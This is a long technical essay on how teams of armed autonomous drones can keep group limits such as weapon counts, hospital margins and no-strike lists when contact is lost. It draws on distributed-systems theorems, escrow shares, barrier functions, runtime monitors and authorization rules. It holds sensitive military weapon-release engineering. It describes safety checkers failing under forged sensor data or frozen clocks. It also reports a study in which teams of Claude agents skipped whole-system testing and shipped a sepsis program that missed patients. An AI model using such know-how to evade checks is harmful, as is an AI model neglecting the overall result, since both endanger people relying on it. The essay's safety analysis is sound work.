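| At most one | No more than one drone attacks any launcher | Two drones pick the same launcher, and each attacks it once |
| Required order | A scout checks the bridge for civilians before another drone attacks it | Wind delays the scout, and the attacker starts at its scheduled time |
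| Forbidden combination | The team may block the north road or the south road to the hospital, but not both | One drone hits a launcher on the north road, and another hits one on the south road |
| Someone must keep watch | At least one drone always watches the hospital gate for ambulances | Each of two watchers may leave for five minutes, and both leave at once |

Drones that can reach one another can keep all of these limits by coordinating. Staff can also rewrite each limit as a set of vehicle limits that need no radio. They could assign every launcher to a particular drone, or forbid attacks on the south road. The rewritten limits are usually stricter than the original order. If the drone assigned to launcher 3 crashes, no other drone may attack that launcher, although the original order would have allowed it.

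### Counting to four

If each of the six drones carries two weapons instead of one, a limit of two releases per drone permits all twelve. In a better design, every drone radios each release to the others, and all of them stop when the shared count reaches four. This works while all six are in contact. If a ridge splits them into two groups of three, as before, each group can release four weapons, for a total of eight.

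In general, a group of n drones that counts only its own releases can reach 4 or 2n of them, whichever is smaller, and the team's worst case is the total across all groups. A group of five and a lone drone can release six weapons. Three pairs can release twelve, as many as they could with no shared count. An early split is worse than a late one. If the team releases two weapons before splitting into two groups of three, each group can release only two more, so the worst case is six weapons instead of the eight possible when the team splits before any release.

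Advance shares avoid the problem by dividing a group-wide allowance into a separate limit for each drone before contact is lost. If the team is allowed four releases, drones 1 to 4 might each get one, and drones 5 and 6 none. The total then cannot exceed four, however the team is split, because each drone can stay within its share without information about the others.

The drawback is that the team loses a share whenever the drone holding it crashes before firing. If drones 1 and 2 crash before firing, the team loses two permitted releases, even though drones 5 and 6 still carry four weapons. Suppose each drone has a one-in-five chance of crashing before it can fire, independently of the others. The team then keeps all four shares only 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power), and is left with two or fewer about 18% of the time. If the commander handed out six shares to allow for losses,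 at least five of the six drones would survive 66% of the time, and the team could then break the limit.

Shares can also end up in the wrong place. If all four holders are west of the ridge and the launchers have driven east, the eastern drones may not fire. It would be safer to split the shares evenly between the drones most likely to end up on each side.

Loading only four weapons would enforce the limit without any software. Staff may still want twelve on board so that a human can approve more attacks if contact returns, or so that the team has spares if some drones crash.

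### Why better software cannot remove the choice

No protocol can guarantee that both halves keep firing while the true total is below four and stop once it reaches four. This follows from a theorem that Gilbert and Lynch proved in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. The theorem concerns a value that several computers share, such as the number of weapons released so far. If the network can lose messages, no design can guarantee both that every request gets an answer and that every answer is up to date.

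In the proof, two groups of computers lose every message sent between them. Someone changes the value in one group, and later someone asks the other group for it. The second group has received the same messages as if the value had never changed, so it gives the old value. Likewise, an eastern drone's records are the same whether the western drones have released four weapons or none. The eastern drone can hold fire, which may leave permitted releases unused, or it can fire and risk breaking the limit.

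Gilbert and Lynch also proved a version for computers whose clocks all run at the same rate. With a clock, a drone can detect that a reply is overdue and switch to more cautious behaviour, but it still can't tell what the other half of the team has done.

Gilbert and Lynch's later review, *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, presents the result as one case of a wider conflict between safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). It adds that agreement can't be guaranteed in a network that can split, so the two halves of a drone team can't be sure of agreeing on a new division of targets. However, a designer can choose a different trade-off for each function. During a split, the team might stop releasing weapons but continue to search, since a duplicated search does little harm.

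The theorem is about guarantees against every possible pattern of lost messages. In practice, the drones can wait out a 20-second gap in contact during a 40-minute mission. The choice becomes serious when the gap may outlast the time window.

### A test for limits that need no contact

Drones can respect the hospital margin without any contact, so the theorem evidently doesn't affect every limit. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, give a test for which limits need contact. The test starts with two copies of a database that satisfies a rule. Each copy can change in any way that still satisfies the rule, and the two are then merged. If every possible merged result satisfies the rule, the copies can work without communicating. Otherwise, no design can guarantee the rule while both copies keep accepting changes independently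 and later combine their results.

The hospital margin still holds when the records of two half-teams are merged, because any forbidden impact in the merged record must already have been in one of the halves. The limit of four weapons fails, because four releases in each half add up to eight. Bailis and colleagues give the example of a database that must always contain at least one user. If two copies start with the same two users and each deletes a different one, each copy still has one user, but the merged database has none. Two drones at the hospital gate fail in the same way if each leaves on the basis that the other is still there.

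Whether a rule holds when the team splits depends on the permitted actions as well as on the rule itself. If drones may join the watch but never leave it, the rule that someone must keep watch holds after any split. A limit on duplicate attacks can fail if both halves of the team may claim any launcher, since both could claim launcher 5, but it holds if each half may claim launchers only from its own part of the list. Bailis and colleagues find the same with identity numbers for new employees, which two offices can issue safely if each has its own range.

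The test covers only stated rules. If the order includes the north road to the hospital but omits the south road, the drones can pass the test and still cut the hospital off. A drone team also can't take back a fifth weapon the way a database can cancel one of two conflicting bookings once its copies reconnect, so the analysis for weapons has to come before launch.

### Moving shares and losing them

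Databases also use shares allotted in advance, a technique called escrow. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a counter of this kind, built for data centres in different parts of the world. In the paper's example, the counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, so the sites can subtract 30 in total. Three sites might each hold the right to subtract 10, and each can use its share without asking the others.

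A site can also transfer a right to another site. The sender deducts the right from its own balance first, and the receiver adds it only when the message arrives. Suppose drone 2 sends its share to drone 5 and the radio fails halfway. Neither drone can use the share until the message gets through, but the team still can't release a fifth weapon. If drone 2 instead waited for an acknowledgement before deducting the share, both drones might hold it at once.

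Balegas and colleagues started a counter at 6,000 and had varying numbers of users subtract from it at the same time. An ordinary replicated counter went past its limit, by more as the number of users grew, while the counters with shares never did. Most subtractions were fast, but as the total ran low, sites more often had to request rights from one another, which drones out of contact could not do. To make these requests less frequent, the database evens out the shares in the background. A site with fewer rights requests half the difference between its holdings and those of a site with more. A drone team could do the same while its radios still work.

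When a data centre fails permanently, the others can recover its rights because they have a record of what it held. A drone team can't safely do this during a split. If drone 1 is silent, it may have crashed, or it may be behind the ridge with its share unused. A scheduled handover doesn't help. If drone 1 fired at 14:20 and its share passes to drone 5 at 14:25, drone 5 has no record of the shot, and the team can release five weapons. The team has to treat the share as lost unless another drone can establish that drone 1 never fired and no longer can.

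### Proofs that safe parts can form an unsafe whole

The limit on weapons fails when drones lose contact with one another, but some other limits fail because the drones are in contact. Two proofs from 2026 concern this second kind of failure.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a counterexample with three elements: two abilities, u1 and u2, and a forbidden outcome, f, that requires both. One agent has only u1 and another has only u2, so they can bring about f together but not alone. For drones, suppose f is an attack on a vehicle that no camera has identified. An unarmed scout has a radar that locates vehicles without identifying them. An armed drone can strike any coordinates it receives, but on its own it has only the coordinates of vehicles its camera has identified. Each drone passes when tested alone, but once the scout sends radar positions to the armed drone, the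 pair can attack a vehicle that no camera has identified.

The proof assumes that some outcomes need several abilities at once, that agents pool all their abilities, and that abilities never run out. Drones pool their abilities only while they can communicate, so this danger is greatest when the radios between them work. The assumption that abilities never run out fits radars and permissions better than weapons, which are used up. Because the method is based on what a team could do, it would count a team with twelve weapons as able to exceed a limit of four even before takeoff.

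Spera also offers a check in which staff list the smallest combinations of abilities that lead to a forbidden outcome. A team is unsafe exactly when its combined abilities include one of these combinations. Compiling the full list can take a very long time for a large system, but comparing a team with it is quick. In the example, staff could make the pair safe by having the armed drone reject coordinates from other drones.

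Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new, since security engineers have long dealt with permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. A provisional patent on the method gives Spera a commercial interest in it, but the proof has only three elements, so anyone can check it by hand.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives an example of two agents that are harmless alone but cause harm together through a single message. One agent sends the number 7 and stops. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7, and otherwise stops. Real drones could fail like this if one manufacturer's scout sends code 7 to mean "picture taken" and another manufacturer's armed drone treats code 7 as "target confirmed".

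They also prove that no list of approved agents can be exactly right. Suppose we add an agent that sends the number 8 and another that is dangerous only when it receives an 8. The agent that sends 7 is safe with the one made dangerous by 8, and the agent that sends 8 is safe with the one made dangerous by 7. All four therefore belong on the list, but the list would also approve pairing each sender with the agent that its number makes dangerous.

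This proof doesn't rule out a stricter list that leaves out some safe pairs. Testers could approve only drones that keep their limits whatever messages they receive, which would exclude both agents that wait for a number. That standard is sensible for the hospital margin, and testers could look for violations by sending each drone false and garbled messages. It doesn't help with a shared count of four weapons, because a drone that has missed a message can exceed the total while its own records show it within the limit.

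Franco and Gershenson also show that checking the whole team at once settles whether it is safe, provided that each agent's memory and running time are limited. But this can be a lot of work, because the team can have so many joint states. If each drone's software can be in 1,000 states, six drones have 10^18 joint states.

A team can also break a group limit without any messages between its members. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes bank software that lowers an applicant's credit score when the data are uncertain. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thinner credit files and so gets lower scores. Every component passes its own check that equal scores lead to equal decisions, yet the bank approves fewer loans for the group with thinner files, because the components' check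 and the bank's rule measure different things.

Similarly, six drones with the same map might all choose the same low-risk route over the same village. If each stays within its limit but adds a 1-in-10,000 risk of a crash there, the village faces a total risk of about 6 in 10,000. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues also list failures in which valid permissions combine into an action nobody authorised. If one drone may mark vehicles for closer inspection and another may attack marked vehicles, marking a vehicle in effect approves an attack on it.

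These are all existence proofs. They show that a team can break its group limits even when every drone passes its individual checks, but they don't show how often real drone teams break those limits.

### Contracts between drones

Engineers can often use assume-guarantee contracts to show that the team keeps a group limit. A contract for one drone lists assumptions about the other drones and its surroundings, and states what its software guarantees if those assumptions hold. Engineers then prove that the drones' guarantees together imply the group limit. They also have to back every assumption with another drone's guarantee or with a fact that someone has checked.

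To keep the team to its limit of four weapons, each drone could guarantee never to release more than its current share, and to deduct any share it gives away before sending it. This assumes that the shares loaded before take-off add up to four, and that any share a drone receives has already been deducted by the sender. Transfers then never increase the total, so the team can't release more than four weapons. Testers can check each drone's guarantee separately and add up the loaded shares once, without staging every possible split.

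The assumptions also need testing. Balegas and colleagues assume that a computer restarts after a crash with its memory intact. A drone that restarts in flight and reloads its original share could fire again on a share it has already used. Testers should therefore restart a drone's computer just after it has released a weapon and check its share afterwards.

Contracts that depend on each other also need careful wording. Suppose drones 5 and 6 both watch the hospital gate, and each guarantees to watch whenever the other is watching. If both leave together, both have kept their guarantees, but neither is watching the gate. Each should instead guarantee to watch at any moment if the other has watched at every earlier moment. At the start there are no earlier moments, so both must watch. Because both watched then, both must watch at the next moment, and so on.

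If the radio link between them fails, neither drone can tell whether the other has left, so the cautious design is for both to stay. That keeps the gate under watch only until the batteries run out. The contract must therefore also assume that each drone has enough charge to last the whole mission.

Spera considers contracts one of the closest relatives of the three-element framework, but notes that they check a fixed set of parts against a property already specified. This is less of a drawback for a drone team that takes off with a written order, but the team shrinks when drones crash, so the contracts must also cover smaller teams. This is simple for shares, because losing a drone can only lower the number of possible releases. It is harder for keeping watch, because the drone that crashes may be the other watcher.

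### Verifying swarms of any size

Engineers can also use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model of the team can reach and reports any that breaks a limit. This quickly becomes difficult as drones are added. If each drone has 50 possible states, six drones have about 15.6 billion joint states. When all six run the same software, it is enough to track how many drones are in each state, not which ones, which reduces the total to about 29 million.

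Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, use counter abstraction to check a small abstract model that covers a swarm of any size. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes another method, which is to look for a cutoff, a team size beyond which adding members doesn't change the result of the check. Some systems have no cutoff, but if the cutoff for a certain limit were four drones, checking teams of up to four would also cover every larger team.

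For simple swarms, this research provides a way to do the analysis of emergent behaviour that Directive 3000.09 requires. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, gives a procedure for deciding whether a swarm of unlimited size has a given property as a whole. The procedure is sound and complete, so it never approves a swarm that lacks the property or rejects one that has it. The paper applies it to an algorithm that makes robots gather into a group.

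These methods assume that all the robots in a swarm behave identically and follow simple local rules, so they would need further work to cover a mixed team of scouts and armed drones. They suit a drone that plans with a large language model even less well, because nobody can write its behaviour down as a short list of states.

Timing also affects whether a team's safety can be verified. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that move between a finite number of locations on a ring whose size isn't fixed in advance. If all the robots move in step, a program can always decide whether they keep a safety rule. If each moves at its own pace, as drones out of contact would, no program can decide this for every algorithm, though it is possible for a certain class of algorithms. This impossibility doesn't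 apply to a fixed team of six drones with limited memory in a known area, but the number of states to check is still large.

In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues study systems that agents can join and leave during a run. These resemble a drone team that suffers losses more closely than fixed teams do. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano add chance events. No program can settle every question about such swarms when their size is unknown, so the procedure in this paper settles only some questions.

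Tests also need to account for faulty robots. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes how Kouvaros and Lomuscio inserted faults into a model of a swarm to find the proportion of faulty robots at which the swarm stopped meeting its specification. It also describes a study by Winfield and Nembrini in which a robot's partial failure caused more trouble than its total failure. The same could easily happen at the hospital gate. The other drones can replace a watching drone that goes completely silent, but they won't replace one whose camera has failed while its radio still reports that it is on watch.

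Proofs of this kind apply to a model, which the real drones may not match. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) reports that robots violated required properties in simple simulations, detailed simulations and physical trials. In a fire-exit scenario, the probability that a robot entered a restricted zone differed between the detailed simulation and the physical trials. The researchers expected some difference because the robots moved partly at random and small inaccuracies built up. They could not run enough physical trials to find out whether the averages would agree.

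### When the team members are AI agents

The members of a team that plans with language models may also fail to check the joint result at all. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on software projects and consulting proposals, so the results are only indirect evidence about drones.

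One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Among 100 patients there were 28 cases, so the agents had to catch at least 27. Treating 27 people at $4,000 each costs $108,000, which exceeds the $100,000 budget for all 100. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed. A single agent did the whole job in one condition, and in the other a manager divided it among eight programmers who couldn't message one another.

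With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. So neither testing a single agent nor testing a team on a different task predicted how a team would behave.

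Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they discovered it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers statistically adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

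This explanation is plausible but not certain. Another Claude model labelled the transcripts. It received each run's final results before reading the transcript, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document of safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished product and authorized to change anyone's code. The document appeared to make agents more cautious in their own parts, and the lead made it more likely that someone tested the whole system.

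A drone team could also put one drone in charge of its group limits. But the programmers' safety lead could always reach every file, while the lead drone may lose contact with half the team. That half would then need its own lead, and unless the two leads had divided the team's four permitted releases between them beforehand, each could allow four, for a total of eight.

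## How drones enforce limits during silence

Drones that lose contact with their lead drone have to stay within their limits using only what they have on board. In most designs, a planner proposes an action, a simpler program checks it against the limits, and a fallback replaces it if it fails.

Suppose that at 14:31 the planner on drone 3 proposes to release a weapon at a launcher 620 metres from the hospital wall. The checker confirms that the launcher is still on the list and that drone 3 still has a release left. It subtracts 40 metres for the weapon's usual scatter, which leaves 580 metres, and adds 50 seconds for the fall, which puts the impact well before 14:40. The checker therefore allows the release. If the launcher then drives 100 metres towards the hospital, the same calculation gives 480 metres, so the checker blocks the release and the drone circles instead.

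Engineers call this runtime assurance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is threatened. Testers then don't have to verify the planner, which may be a huge neural network, if they can verify the checker and the fallback. Most checkers look only for immediate dangers such as collisions. The driving framework also checks whether a command leaves the rest of the mission feasible, including whether enough budget remains. A drone might need this check to avoid flying so far that it lacks the battery to go around the hospital on its way home.

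The checker should also work differently from the planner. Cleland-Huang and colleagues check their search-and-rescue plans with a language model, which can catch problems that no written rule covers. But a model that makes an error about the scene when planning may repeat it when checking.

### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary, stored as coordinates, that the drone's software should keep it from crossing. The order at the quarry limits where weapons land, so a drone could fly over the hospital without violating the order. Staff may still want a geofence around the hospital, because a drone flying over it could crash there with its warhead aboard.

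Geofences can behave differently in the air than in simulation. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports field tests of PX4, an open-source autopilot. The geofences behaved inconsistently, and the drones often registered breaches earlier than expected. Two failures found in simulation, both involving geofences, did not recur in the field. Registering a breach early is safer than registering it late, but it can still interrupt a permitted attack.

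To score a geofence, testers need to know what would have happened without it. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025), a study of ground vehicles, predicts the vehicle's path with no intervention. It then counts false alarms and cases where the controller intervened but the vehicle still crossed the boundary. If a drone would cross the boundary in 30 of 100 simulated flights without a geofence, a geofence that intervenes in all 100 might prevent every breach, but it would also disrupt 70 flights that would have stayed inside.

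### Braking before the boundary

A drone can't stop instantly, so the checker has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Control barrier functions are a way to calculate when. Engineers define a safety margin, h, that is positive when the drone is safe and zero when it has no room left. The checker then allows only actions that satisfy this inequality:

`dh/dt ≥ −γh`

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. A margin that starts positive therefore never falls below zero, provided the drone can always carry out the action that the inequality requires.

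Distance alone would be a poor margin, because a drone ten metres from the boundary might be hovering or flying straight at it. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, use a margin that accounts for braking. In one dimension, for a fixed boundary, it becomes:

`h = √(2as) − v`

s is the distance to the boundary, v is the speed towards it, and a is the drone's maximum braking. √(2as) is the highest speed from which the drone can stop before the boundary. With this margin, the inequality requires braking of at least av/√(2as) − γh.

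Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and uses a γ of 0.2 per second. At 160 metres from the boundary, the highest safe speed is 40 metres per second, so h is 20 and the drone doesn't have to brake. At 90 metres, h is 10 and the drone has to brake at about 1.3 metres per second squared. If it were still flying at 20 metres per second at 40 metres from the boundary, h would be zero and it would have to brake at the full 5 metres per second squared.

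The calculation fails if the drone can't brake as hard as the checker assumes. Wu and colleagues simulated a heavy drone flying towards a person who walked straight at it. When the checker used a lighter drone's braking figure and the highest value of γ, it called for harder braking than the heavy drone could manage in every encounter, and the drone came too close in 48% of them. With the heavy drone's own figure, neither problem occurred at any setting. Testers should therefore measure braking with a full load of weapons.

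### An F-16 that resisted its pilot

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of a barrier function on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The software repeatedly predicted the path the aircraft would take if it began a level 180-degree turn at that moment, and used the smallest safety margin along that path as h. It then blended the pilot's commands with those for the turn, giving the turn a weight of e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant. The pilot therefore had almost full control far from any limit, but the turn would have taken over completely if the aircraft had reached one.

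In September 2024, a pilot tried to break through a geofence and exceed altitude and g-force limits. The aircraft completed all 14 test points and stayed within the geofence and altitude limits. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the software capped the command and the real controls responded in a more complex way than it modeled. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near an altitude limit as control shifted between the pilot and the software. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by letting the software take more control from the pilot, but chose not to.

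This is strong evidence that a barrier function can work on a real, fast aircraft, though it involved only one aircraft and a few kinds of limit. Deliberate attack would also suit drones as a test method. Testers could replace the planner with one that repeatedly plans strikes on a mock hospital, and see whether the checker stops every one.

### Wrong positions and late data

The braking formula depends on an accurate distance to the boundary. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes a geofence system with a total delay of 1,033 milliseconds, about 1,000 of which came from a GPS module that updated only once a second. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 21 metres in that time. If its position reading is off by another 30 metres, a drone that appears to be 40 metres outside the boundary may already be 11 metres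 inside. Engineers can add these 51 metres of possible error to the 40-metre stopping distance, so that full braking starts at least 91 metres from the boundary.

Zongo and Wei (2026) found in simulated delivery traffic that allowing for the worst case doesn't always help (*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*). Each run had about 65 drones, which could avoid one another only by changing speed. A learned program kept them at least 100 metres apart almost all the time when their positions were accurate. The researchers then introduced position errors of up to 60 metres, chosen to hide danger.

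Zongo and Wei tried two remedies, both based on the most dangerous traffic picture consistent with the errors. A barrier check that overruled unsafe actions made no measurable difference. Giving the worst-case picture to the learned program instead reduced near collisions from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02. Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the barrier looking only one second ahead, which disrupted manoeuvres that the program had learned to make over many steps.

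Drones may still need barrier checks. The one tested here was designed by hand, added after training, and limited to three possible actions. A hospital margin also calls for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the planner, and correcting the planner's information doesn't provide one. When the positions were accurate, the correction increased near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. A team could use both methods, but testers would have to try them together under both good and bad navigation.

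### When the checker fails

A safety checker can reject a command and still fail to stop it from being carried out. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) simulated two drones and a ground vehicle defending a coast against an intruding drone. Each vehicle had a safety board that could veto commands if, for example, an obstacle was too close or the vehicle was tilting too far. At first, the program that steered the vehicle also had to enforce the veto. When the researchers altered that program to ignore the board, the drone hit a building in all ten runs. They then added a separate gate between the program and the autopilot, which passed on only commands that the board had approved. With the same board and thresholds, the drone stopped about six metres from the building in all ten runs.

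The board's clock was another weakness. The board rejected old sensor readings, so when the researchers held its clock at zero, it vetoed every command and grounded a healthy vehicle. When they froze the clock at a plausible later time, it failed to detect that the sensors had stopped sending data. It still reacted to a reading of a nearby obstacle, because that check didn't use the clock. Borghoff and colleagues recommend an independent timer that an attacker can't manipulate. Armed drones would need one too, because if a drone's clock froze at 14:30, an approval that ends at 14:40 would never expire.

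The Guarded Swarms design calls for the final safeguard to be an analog circuit separate from all the software. The simulation ran the safeguard as a program on the same computer as everything else, so it tested its logic but not its physical separation.

Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, also propose a separate hardware monitor and calculate how good it would have to be. They want fewer than one uncontrolled crash in ten million flight hours, and assume that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor itself once in 100 million. If C is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches, this requires:

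`10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷`

The monitor therefore has to catch more than 99.91% of the faults. If the flight computer fails ten times as often, the figure rises to 99.991%. The failure rates are assumptions, and nobody has yet built or flown the design.

Neither safeguard can verify that a human approved a target. When Borghoff and colleagues fed their system forged radar, radio and camera data for a nonexistent intruder, it confirmed the threat in all 20 runs. It launched a mission in the ten runs where the supervisor authorised one, and only the supervisor's refusal prevented a launch in the other ten. A supervisor can't refuse a mission while the team is out of contact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that certain classes of engagement should need a separate electronic permission from each of several officers, so that one compromised component can't authorise force. For a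 silent team, the officers would have to give permission before contact ends. A separate circuit on each drone could then block weapon release outside the approved area and time.

### When limits conflict

Suppose three drones are in a valley too narrow for them to turn or climb out of the way. They must stay at least 50 metres apart, and each can speed up or brake at 5 metres per second squared. The middle drone is hovering while the other two approach it from opposite sides at 20 metres per second. Each is 80 metres from the middle drone, which leaves 30 metres to spare.

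Checking one pair at a time reveals no problem. If the left drone brakes while the middle one accelerates away from it, they need only 20 metres. The same is true of the middle and right drones. But the middle drone can't accelerate in both directions at once. The outer drones need 40 metres each to stop, 80 in total, and have only 60 between them, so two of the drones will come too close whatever they do.

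Wu and colleagues prove that such situations exist for any three robots of the kind they study if the checker considers only pairs and assumes full braking for each pair. Small teams benefit if the checker assumes weaker braking, but for any fixed reduction, the problem returns in some larger team.

The researchers also simulated a warehouse where drones and ground robots worked among people who ignored them. Without a safety filter, every run had a violation. With the filter, 20% to 70% of runs still had one, and the highest share was in a scenario with 32 robots. All 466 violations they traced began within a second after a robot's limits conflicted, so that it could satisfy each limit alone but not all of them together. When they trained the planner with the filter switched on, the share of runs with a violation fell to between 11% and 65%.

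When limits conflict, Wu and colleagues' filter compromises between them, giving each the same weight. A military team shouldn't do this, because entering the hospital's margin is much worse than scraping another drone. Staff need to rank the limits in the mission order, and testers need to create conflicts on purpose to see whether the drones follow the ranking. Wu and colleagues list priorities that favour people as future work.

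Conflicts can also trap a single drone. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), a study of faults in open-source autopilots, found that a drone running PX4 could bounce between two no-fly zones. When the drone drifted into one, the recovery software pushed it backwards into the other, which triggered a push in the opposite direction.

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report far fewer violations. A learned planner gives each simulated robot a nearby destination. A fixed controller tracks how much room is left before each limit and removes any part of the movement that would break one. Guo and colleagues prove that this keeps the whole team safe if all the robots start safe and certain assumptions hold.

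Across six simulated environments, two of which used drones in three dimensions, 98.6% to 99.9% of robots stayed safe for the whole run. The researchers trace the violations to three gaps between the proof and the simulation. The proof assumes continuous control, but the simulated controller acted in steps. Each robot considered only its nearest neighbours and obstacles, and its view of its surroundings was incomplete. All three gaps would exist on real drones. For example, a drone that flies at 20 metres per second and checks its limits ten times a second moves two metres between checks.

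These percentages count robots, whereas Wu and colleagues count runs with any violation, so the two results aren't directly comparable. If each of six drones had a 98.6% chance of staying safe, independently of the others, all six would do so in only about 92% of runs. (Collisions usually involve two drones at once, so the real figure would probably be somewhat higher.)

The controller also can't complete a mission by itself. In one environment, with a simple planner that steered robots straight toward their goals, 97.6% of robots stayed safe, but only 49% both stayed safe and reached their goals. The learned planner raised the share that did both to 87%.

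### Authority that ages

Even a perfect checker may be using old permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for once-valid authority that becomes stale or excessive as the task changes. For example, at 14:15 families take shelter in a school near the quarry, and the brigade adds the school to the no-strike list. Drones 1 to 3 receive the new list, version 8, but drones 4 to 6 are behind the ridge and still have version 7. If drone 5 attacks a launcher beside the school at 14:20, it complies with version 7 but violates version 8.

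Version numbers solve only part of this problem. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each authorisation carries the number of the policy it was issued under, and the checker rejects it if that number is out of date. But drone 5 cannot find out that version 8 exists, so the numbers become useful only once it meets drone 2 and the two can compare lists.

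The drones then need a rule for combining their lists without a human. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that authority only narrow as one software agent passes it to another. A drone team could apply the same principle by adopting every no-strike area on either list and keeping only targets on both. A false message could still shut the team down by declaring the whole box a no-strike area, so the drones should accept only restrictions that carry the brigade's digital signature.

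A drone may also receive a new limit and fail to apply it. *Mission (Im)Possible* found that PX4 checks a mission against the geofence before the flight, but doesn't check it again if the geofence changes during the mission. The drone can then fly into an area that the new geofence excludes. Testers should therefore add a no-strike area mid-flight, directly on the planned route.

The commander can limit the damage from old permissions in several ways:

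| Rule | Example | Main risk | Cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | The approval ends at 14:40 | Until then, a drone may act on an approval that a human has withdrawn | The team can't attack a launcher it finds at 14:41 |
| Standing approval | The approval lasts until a human withdraws it | The withdrawal may never arrive | None at first, but the commander may dare to approve fewer targets |
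| Automatic narrowing | After ten minutes of silence, the team may attack only launchers it has tracked without a break; after twenty, it may only search | A drone may make a bad attack before its authority narrows | The team loses options gradually, and testers have more rules to check |

An expiry time seems the best starting point for a team out of contact, because it puts a definite end to the risk. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, mission authority expires at limits set in the plan, and any withdrawal of that authority takes effect when the link returns. *The Agent Operating System* adds that the record should state the longest delay in withdrawal that the commander will tolerate. For high-risk actions, it recommends short-lived permissions that the agent confirms online, which would rule out any attack during silence.

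If a team's authority ends after ten minutes of silence, the enemy can disarm the team by jamming it for ten minutes. Jamming can't make authority end sooner if it expires at a fixed time of day. If authority narrows automatically during silence, a ten-minute jam removes only part of it.

Very short expiry times also cause problems. In the coastal simulation, a confirmed threat remained valid for about 18 seconds. The system launched a mission in every run when the supervisor took up to ten seconds to decide, and in none when the supervisor took twenty. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking for approval too often tires people and leads them to grant broad, lasting permissions. A commander who has to renew an approval every two minutes may well give a standing one instead.

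The commander can also limit the number of actions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) argues that an expiry time gives a fast software agent more opportunity to do harm than a slow one, whereas a cap on actions limits both equally. Advance shares already cap the number of weapons, but each approval should also state how many attacks it covers. Borghoff and colleagues discovered the need for such a limit by accident, when an early version of their software kept generating new missions against the same intruder for as long as a single authorisation was valid. Two drones sent after the intruder collided.

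The evidence for an attack can also become outdated. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) distinguishes evidence that is already too old from a decision that takes too long. A drone might have a 30-second-old picture of a launcher, or it might have a fresh picture but take so long to check it that the launcher reaches a crowded bridge. The checker should block the attack in both cases, but the drone needs a newer picture in the first case and a faster check in the second.

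### What the drone does instead

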